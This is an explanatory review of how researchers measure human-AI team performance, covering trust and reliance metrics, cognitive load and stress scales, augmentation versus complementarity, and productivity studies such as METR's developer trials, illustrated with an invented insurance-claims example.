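# Measuring human-AI team performance: trust calibration, cognitive load and stress

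## What is measured, and what makes a measure good

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, usually with a person making the final decision. For example, a doctor may read scans with the help of a diagnostic model, or a clerk may settle insurance claims using a program that recommends an answer. Researchers who study these teams come mostly from human-computer interaction and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They want to know whether the team does better work than the person alone, whether the person follows the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, and how much effort and strain working with the system involves.

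Testing an AI by itself does not show how well people will perform with it. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The report adds that a person may perform worse with an AI than without one. It therefore lists several kinds of measure: outcomes such as quality and completion time, cognitive processes such as workload, teamwork such as communication, and trust. For trust, it found a growing number of competing rating scales whose quality researchers had not yet established.

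### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on AI advice use the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, then sees an advisor's answer, then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this set-up to study advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a 2006 paper by Bonaccio and Dalal for the framework and dates the surge of studies with an AI as the advisor to around 2020.

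A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a prediction with two possible answers, and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a plain-language explanation, and the participant predicts and rates their confidence again. The experimenter attributes any change between the two answers to the advice, though some of it may come from the participant reconsidering the question.

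*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. Showing the advice together with the question is probably closer to how many people use AI at work, but it leaves no first answer to compare with the final one. Twenty of the 22 papers also used lay people or crowd workers, so most findings from this design are about people who do not do the task for a living.

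Take an invented case. A claims reviewer judges 100 insurance claims as valid or invalid, first alone and then with an AI adviser. The counts for the reviewer's first answers and the AI's advice are these:

| Invented case: 100 claims | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Reviewer wrong alone | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

After seeing the advice, the reviewer is right on 79 claims.

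The design cannot show whether the reviewer relied on the advice for the 58 claims in the first cell. On those claims the reviewer's first answer already matches the advice, so a final answer that also matches it could come from a reviewer who weighed the advice carefully or from one who never looked at it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a general rule that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

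The design also suits some kinds of AI better than others. A program that outputs "valid" or "invalid" gives advice that a person can only accept or reject. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft may keep one paragraph and rewrite another without ever having had a first answer of their own. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, the few studies of reliance on language models had used only true-or-false judgements of factual statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the one-line advice with a conversation of up to five minutes, but its questions still had only two possible answers.

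### Accuracy, trust, reliance and the team's result

The invented case already includes two of the four things that people often confuse, system accuracy and the team's result. System accuracy is how often the AI is right on the task, which is 80 times in 100. It depends on both the AI and the batch of claims, so a harder batch would lower it. The team's result is the quality of the final answers, 79 right in 100. An evaluator can't learn from either number what the reviewer thought of the AI or which answers the reviewer changed.

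Trust is what the reviewer thinks of the AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, process controllers and other machines, gives the definition that most researchers use. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Others had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as risky behaviour itself. Lee and See distinguished these with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they have to ask people about it.

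Trust questions must also specify who or what is being trusted. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teaming, separates trust in the AI from trust between the human teammates, trust in the mixed team, and trust in the organisation that uses the system. A reviewer might trust the program but distrust the insurer that installed it, and a vaguely worded question would not distinguish the two.

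Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, such as following or rejecting its advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis favour a definition of appropriate reliance in which the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly. Researchers have proposed several competing metrics for this. A good team result does not prove that reliance was appropriate, because someone who copies every answer from a very accurate system will score well without having judged any of them.

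Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Later studies support this. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) told interviewers that AI hallucinates, reasons shallowly and is weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, stated trust correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following. The correlations were negative in the separate experimental conditions, so the moderate figure is hard to interpret.

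The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that people's opinions of an assistant don't always match their reliance on it. Participants had four conversations with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure of. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave way to the assistant with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, yet people in this group still rated the two assistants differently on how deceptive they were. Jones and colleagues write that participants "trust" an assistant a certain percentage of the time, but they measured reliance.

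A person's trust in a system should match the system's capabilities, a match that Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation failed. Distrust, which falls short of the capabilities, leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

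To be fully calibrated, a person's trust has to match the AI's accuracy from case to case as well as on average. Lee and See add resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the AI in the invented case does well on routine claims and badly on unusual ones. A reviewer who trusts it moderately on both may be well calibrated overall and still get many claims wrong.

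### Cognitive load and stress

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes relative to what the person can give. Human factors researchers usually call it mental workload, and they still disagree about what exactly it is. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60 definitions. One of the most common comes from Hart and Staveland, who devised the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a six-item rating scale. They define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance, as reported in *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*. The survey also expresses workload as the resources the task requires divided by the resources the person has available.

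Because of this ratio, the same claim with the same advice can load a trainee heavily and an experienced reviewer hardly at all, so load depends on the reviewer as well as the software. An AI adviser can raise or lower load, since it may spare the reviewer some searching but add the work of checking its recommendations. According to *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), the main reason to measure load is that knowing how much mental effort a task takes helps to predict how the operator and the system will respond. Two reviewers who both get 79 claims right, one easily and one at the limit of their capacity, are unlikely to do equally well at the end of a long shift.

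Stress is psychological or physical strain that arises when demands seem to a person to exceed their ability to cope. It may be acute, lasting minutes or hours, or chronic. Stress depends on how the person appraises the situation, and Longo and colleagues use appraisal theory to explain why the same work can affect people differently in a simulator and on the job. An operator doing real work is more likely to see a threat, while a participant in a simulation may see a challenge. This difference is a reason for caution about stress readings from laboratory studies.

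*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* distinguishes load from stress, since stress can occur when load is low and a very demanding task need not be stressful. For example, a reviewer with an easy queue may be stressed because a manager counts every mistake, while one absorbed in a difficult claim with plenty of time may be working hard and feel fine. Still, load and stress often rise together, and heavy load can cause stress. They also have similar physical effects, including changes in heart rhythm, pupil size and skin temperature.

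The term "stress" can be misleading because the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for everything outside the person that acts on their mind, good or bad, and "mental strain" for its immediate effect on them. In a study that follows the standard, high "stress" can therefore mean just that the job was demanding.

### How researchers judge a measure

Trust, load and felt stress cannot be observed directly, so a score for any of them needs evidence that it is reliable and valid. Reliability is the consistency of a measure across its items, raters or occasions, so "system accuracy" is a better term than "reliability" for how often an AI is right. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the thing named. Rey-Becerra and colleagues describe validation as an accumulation of evidence from several sources, and claim to provide only part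 of it in their own study. The word "validated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the following checks were done.

**Internal consistency** is the extent to which the items of a scale give similar answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

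In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate candidate items. The five trust items that remained after automated selection and expert review had an average correlation of 0.75, which gives an alpha of 5 × 0.75 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.94, the value they report. High alphas are easy to overinterpret. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 0.90 because there are so many of them, and a short scale can score high because its items are near-paraphrases. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their scale covers a narrow range.

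**Factor structure** is the number of separate things that the items appear to measure, judged from which answers rise and fall together. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the most popular trust questionnaire, whose 12 items are supposed to form one scale, on 1,485 people who watched videos of AI systems. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a model with one. One fit index, which should reach 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952. A second index also improved but still missed its target, so the two-factor model is not a perfect fit.

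**Convergent validity** is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. Kopka and colleagues' trust items correlated at 0.67 with the same older questionnaire.

**Discriminant validity**, also called divergent validity, means that a scale does not correlate strongly with measures of something else. None of the correlations between the TAIGHA subscales and four NASA-TLX items exceeded 0.25, so the scale measures something other than load. The researchers left out the two NASA-TLX items on performance and frustration because they expected those to be related to trust. The choice is defensible, but it made the test easier to pass.

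A measure has **sensitivity** if its score changes when the thing it measures changes. Rey-Becerra and colleagues had 96 volunteers work in a simulated control room, with one task in one session and three at once in another. Ratings on all eight items of a workload questionnaire were higher with three tasks. Making the tasks harder changed only the ratings for visual and manual demand. The volunteers also reported drawing on their capacity for speech, although no task required them to speak. The questionnaire's alpha was around 0.9 throughout, so high consistency does not guarantee that each item measures what it is meant to.

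**Prediction of an outcome**, or criterion validity, is whether a score forecasts something that matters outside the questionnaire. Kopka and colleagues gave 385 people a description of a patient's symptoms, asked what they would do, showed them AI advice and asked again. Among the 146 whose first answer differed from the advice, trust measured with a scale written for one specific use correlated at 0.35 with switching to the advice (uncertainty range 0.20 to 0.49), compared with 0.24 for an older questionnaire (0.09 to 0.39). The researchers take this as a point in favour of the specific scale. They may be right, but the two ranges overlap heavily, and even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in who switched.

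## Measuring whether people do better with the AI

To tell whether an AI helps, an evaluator needs three scores on the same tasks: the person working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. In the invented case, the reviewer alone gets 70 of 100 claims right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 79. The reviewer gets nine more claims right with the AI than without it, but the insurer would have got 80 right with no reviewer by accepting every AI recommendation.

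Augmentation means that the team beats the person alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is harder to achieve because the team has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The invented team achieves augmentation but falls just short of complementarity.

Anyone who left out the AI-alone score would miss this and might well credit the rise from 70 to 79 to good teamwork.

If the law requires a person to decide every claim, the insurer mainly needs to know whether its reviewers do better with the program than without it. If the program could settle claims by itself, the insurer also needs to know how well it does alone. The insurer should also look at which claims go wrong, because a count of right answers treats all errors as equal, and the program's 20 errors may cost more than the team's 21.

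*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) adds a fourth figure, the score of an imaginary judge who always picks the better of the person's first answer and the AI's. In the invented case, this judge gets 58 + 12 + 22 = 92 claims right and misses only the eight that both the person and the AI got wrong. Lee calls the team's shortfall from this ceiling regret, which here is 13 claims. Lee treats the ceiling only as a reference point, because a real reviewer would need to know the answers in advance to count on reaching it. It is still useful for diagnosis. If the ceiling were 82, the reviewer and the AI would be making mostly the same mistakes, and better judgement about when to follow the AI could add little. The team's total also doesn't show how many errors the advice corrected and how many it caused, but relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do.

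The scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together have to come from the same claims, and each is easy to get wrong. In the judge-advisor design, the person's first answer also supplies the person-alone score, but someone who knows that advice is coming may put less work into that answer, which would inflate the gain. A separate group working without AI avoids this problem but requires more participants. A chatbot's AI-alone score depends on who writes the prompt. On 100 claims, a score near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so a difference between 79% and 80% could easily be due to chance. The mix of claims also limits how far the scores generalize. The National Academies call for tests at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence, which a batch of routine claims would not provide.

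### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of which did not use generative AI. It reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 effect sizes, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outperformed the better of the two when it was the human, but fell short when it was the AI. A plausible explanation is that people who know the task better than the AI can spot its bad advice, while people who know it less well overrule good advice.

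Generative AI does not seem to have changed these results much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems only, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The interval for this shortfall overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

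Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include an AI-alone score, so the evidence on complementarity comes from 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the team, because the higher of two noisy baseline scores tends to be inflated by chance. The results vary widely, and over 90% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

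Some of that variation follows a pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI raised people's performance most where the AI alone was stronger than the person alone. This fits the 2024 result because a strong AI improves a weaker person's performance a lot, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the judge-advisor design, where both do the whole task. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the patterns as ideas for future experiments.

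The automation is another source of error. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers to keep and 83% of the decisions after full reading. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for 30 papers.

The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Stronger models should make augmentation easier and complementarity harder. If an AI is right on 95 claims out of 100, a reviewer can improve on it only by correcting the five errors, and might wrongly overturn some of the 95 correct answers.

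### Separating the person, the question and the gain

The average gain from working with an AI depends on who took part and how hard the questions were, as well as on the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these three effects with item response theory, a family of models that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Their data come from ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each of 667 people answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

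The model starts with a person working alone. It gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β, and sets the chance of a right answer at

P(right alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. For answers given with the AI, the model replaces θ with a second ability, κ, and adds to the difficulty a term γ for how much harder or easier the question becomes once the AI is available:

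P(right with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ)).

The person's boost from the AI is κ − θ. For a hypothetical person with θ = 0 and κ = 1, and with γ set to zero, the AI raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 73% on a question of difficulty 0. The chance rises from 12% to 27% on a hard question (β = 2) and from 88% to 95% on an easy one (β = −2). The same boost adds 23, 15 or 7 percentage points depending on the question, so raw gains from studies with different questions are hard to compare.

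Three solo answers give little information about any one person. Riedl and Weidmann therefore estimate everyone together in a single model, which pulls each uncertain estimate towards the group average, and they make no claims about individuals. They then compute the predicted chance of a right answer with and without the AI and average the difference. The gain is 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

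People alone got 55.5% right, Llama alone 39% and GPT-4o alone 71%. People working with either model scored higher than people alone or that model alone. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people worked with them, so someone choosing a model by its solo score would have greatly overestimated the difference to users.

The boosts of 16 and 24 points measure augmentation rather than synergy, because they include every case in which the AI supplied the right answer and the person adopted it. Riedl and Weidmann have other evidence for the stronger claim that the collaboration itself adds something. People's odds of a right answer also roughly doubled on questions that the AI could not solve alone. This is impressive, but whether the AI could solve a question alone depends on how the experimenters asked it, and a person who rephrases it may get an answer that the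 model was capable of all along.

They also applied the method to an older dataset by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged texts or solved logic problems, some with AI advice but no conversation. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, so the method does not always show synergy. It is less certain whether conversation explains the difference, because the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

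The people who performed worst alone gained the most from AI. The variance in ability fell from 1.39 alone to 0.58 with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as a 59% narrowing of the skill gap. In standard deviations, the gap narrowed by about 35%, partly because strong performers had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions. Ability alone and ability with AI correlated at only 0.34, so the best solo performers were likely but not certain to remain the best with AI.

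Riedl and Weidmann suspect that skill with AI comes partly from thinking about what the AI knows. They used language models to score people's prompts for signs of this thinking, and higher scores were associated with an additional advantage in the AI condition (0.65 on the model's scale, range 0.02 to 1.26). The low end of that range is close to zero, though the result was stronger when they defined this kind of thinking more narrowly. The design cannot rule out that people with higher scores simply wrote better prompts.

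### Measured and estimated speed: the METR studies

People often hope that AI will save time. This is hard to measure because nobody can do the same piece of work for the first time both with and without AI. Counting output is no substitute. A programmer with an AI may write more lines of code because the code is wordier, or complete more tasks because they split the work into smaller pieces.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most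 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning.

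The measured times were also self-reported, but the developers were reporting how long a task had just taken. They misjudged how that compared with the time the task would have taken without AI, which they had never observed. Nobody else who estimates their own gain from AI has observed it either.

METR's well-known estimate of a 19% slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduces it from METR's public data and shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of average. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The geometric mean of the two ratios, which gives tasks equal weight whatever their length, shows a slowdown of about 10%, but total time falls by 14%. METR's 19% is based on a geometric mean, and the slowdown in its data is 24% when measured by total hours. With a statistical method suited to so few developers,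 Lijo's interval for the 19% just includes zero. Because the developers did each task only once, the data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

The tools have also changed since the first experiment. METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save the returning developers 18% of their time (from 38% saved to 9% lost) and the new ones 4% (from 15% saved to 9% lost). Both ranges include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem of missing data worse.

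Both kinds of selection remove the cases where people expect AI to help most, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is. Timing tasks had also become difficult, because developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

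The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

As people depend more on AI, it becomes harder to measure how they would do without it. METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops developers from choosing what to submit, but makes the work less realistic. Assigning each person to work only with or only without AI also removes the choice between tasks, but it makes recruitment even harder and requires more participants for the same precision.

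### Self-estimated gains

Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking people how much AI helps them, and respondents report large gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both estimates can be accurate. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week and report a huge gain in speed, even though they wouldn't have considered the dashboard worth building without AI.

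The answers may also be too high. Seven people put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged both claims exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The time saved may not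 lead to more findings if laboratories are already full, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Subtracting the 40 points by which METR's developers overestimated their gain would not reliably correct such figures, because nobody knows whether scientists in 2026 are wrong by the same amount. METR knows of only one study that collected estimates and measurements from the same people on the same outcome, its own trial with 16 developers. Self-estimates are easy to collect and worth having as evidence of what people believe about the AI, but an evaluator who wants to know what people produce has to measure it.

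### Speed, errors and quality

Time savings mean little without an error rate. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a financial brief. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, so a comparison based only on time would favor the careless analyst.

Lijo proposes reporting the time saved alongside the change in the share of finished work that contains an error, as judged by an auditor who does not know which work involved AI. If the AI makes people faster and no less accurate, there is nothing to trade off. If it makes them faster but less accurate, the evaluator can compute a break-even cost:

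break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so the break-even time for fixing an error is 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Using the AI saved time overall only if someone could find and repair a wrong answer faster than that, which seems unlikely for most advice to a paying client.

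This figure is useful because the evaluator does not have to decide what an error costs. The insurer can compare the break-even with its own costs, which may be small for a wrongly delayed payment and very large for a wrongly refused operation. However, the method requires errors that someone can count, and much of what people now do with AI is open-ended, such as writing reports, designs, code and plans.

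The usual method for such work is to have experts grade the results, as in GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. By Lijo's reading of GDPval, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. If a person has to review every AI draft that carefully, the work can become at most about 3.6 times as fast, however good the drafts are. In its announcement, OpenAI said models worked roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the review.

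Graders also disagree. When Riedl and Weidmann had people rate 120 conversations for how well the user took the AI's perspective, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13. The formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha also applies to raters. With ten raters, reliability rises to 10 × 0.13 / (1 + 9 × 0.13) = 0.60. Perspective-taking is probably harder to judge than the quality of a report, but an evaluator should measure agreement between graders before relying on a single grader.

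Language models cost less than human graders and agree with one another much more. In the same study, their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but their agreement with the human ratings reached only 0.59. Models may share preferences that people do not have, which is especially worrying when half of the work they grade came from people using a similar model.

Measurements of speed are hard to interpret if quality varies too. Some developers in METR's second experiment said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. The first trial limited this problem by counting the time until the work had passed the project's normal review. Even so, Lijo found that developers spent 14.9 minutes on corrections after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, though the difference could be due to chance.

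### Learning over weeks

Most of these experiments compare people with and without AI over a short period, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their averages do not establish effects on learning or the retention of skill. Performance could improve over time as people learn when the AI fails and how to get more out of it, or decline as they lose practice at the task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research in high-school mathematics suggesting that unrestricted use of generative AI can harm learning.

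Both changes shift the baselines. Suppose that after three months the invented reviewer still gets 79 claims right with the AI but only 65 alone, down from 70. Against the new baseline, the AI's benefit has grown from nine claims to 14, although the team's work is no better and the reviewer has become worse at the job. If the reviewer had instead learned from the AI and now got 75 right alone, the benefit would appear to have shrunk to four.

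An evaluator can avoid this mistake by keeping the original baseline and repeating all three scores at intervals on new claims of similar difficulty. A comparison group that never uses the AI helps separate the AI's effects from those of ordinary experience. Riedl and Weidmann faced a short-term version of this problem because everyone in their main data worked alone first and then with the AI. They added 3,056 answers from a condition with a second solo phase and found that practice and fatigue did not explain the gain.

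Lee suggests testing whether what people learn about an AI lasts and whether it carries over to other kinds of cases and to new versions of the model. New versions seriously complicate any study that runs for months. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the AI-alone score changes, and what the reviewer has learned about where the old version failed may no longer be correct.

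## Measuring whether people follow the AI when it is right

The invented reviewer's gain of nine claims could mean that the advice led to nine corrections and no new errors, or to 20 corrections and 11 new errors. To find out which, an evaluator has to compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer on every claim.

Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table lists them with the counts for the invented case. Its last three columns show how researchers label each combination under the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views of reliance, which Raees and Papangelis distinguish in their review.

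| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Claims (invented) | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
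| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

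So the advice corrected 15 of the reviewer's errors and caused six new ones.

### From counts to metrics

Researchers turn these counts into rates, which differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Metric | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, out of all answers | 87 of 100, or 87% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 21 of 34, or 62% |
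| Over-reliance (traditional) | Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 7 of 80, or 9% |
| RAIR | Own errors corrected by switching, out of all own errors that met right advice | 15 of 22, or 0.68 |
| RSR | Right answers kept, out of all right answers that met wrong advice | 6 of 12, or 0.50 |

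Agreement and switch fraction measure how much a person goes along with the AI, but not whether they should have. Agreement is high whenever the person and the AI are both usually right. A reviewer who never looked at the advice would still agree with the AI on 66 claims (the 58 that both got right and the eight that both got wrong).

Papers sometimes define the same measure differently. In the invented case, over-reliance is 70% by the traditional definition, but 50% (6 of 12) if the evaluator counts only the claims that the reviewer had right at first. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the six answers that went from right to wrong by all initial disagreements, which gives 18% (6 of 34). Switch fraction is also ambiguous. *More Isn't Always Better* describes it as the proportion of cases in which people changed their answer to match the AI's, which could mean 21 of the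 34 initial disagreements or 21 of all 100 cases. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking their denominators.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

The traditional view needs only the advice and the final answer, so it works even when nobody recorded a first answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that without a first answer an evaluator cannot separate reliance from what the person would have done anyway. In the invented case, a reviewer who ignored the AI completely would still score 40% for over-reliance, because eight of the reviewer's own errors happen to match the AI's.

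The traditional rate is still worth reporting if the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. The reviewer let through 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes, and a wrong decision affects the claimant in much the same way whether or not the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the appropriateness view, which consists of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). They count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If both are wrong but the person ends up right, they regard this as collaboration rather than reliance. They also think there is an ethical difference between a person abandoning a right answer because of the AI's advice and a person being unable to solve the case alone.

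RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse.

Experiments on explanations show why it helps to have both measures. Schemmer and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice with or without an explanation. Casolin and colleagues report that explanations raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. Similarly, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

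In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, with 274 people, no style of explanation improved any form of reliance. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, which is about whether the technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. Its labels take some getting used to, since "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to right advice. It uses odds ratios instead of proportions. The first, for aversion to the AI, divides the odds of wrongly keeping one's answer by the odds of rightly switching. The second, for automation bias, divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly keeping one's answer. With *N* cases in total, the invented case gives

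aversion = (7 / 93) / (15 / 85) = 0.43

automation bias = (6 / 94) / (6 / 94) = 1.0.

An aversion ratio below 1 means that right advice persuaded the reviewer more often than not, and a bias ratio above 1 would mean that wrong advice did.

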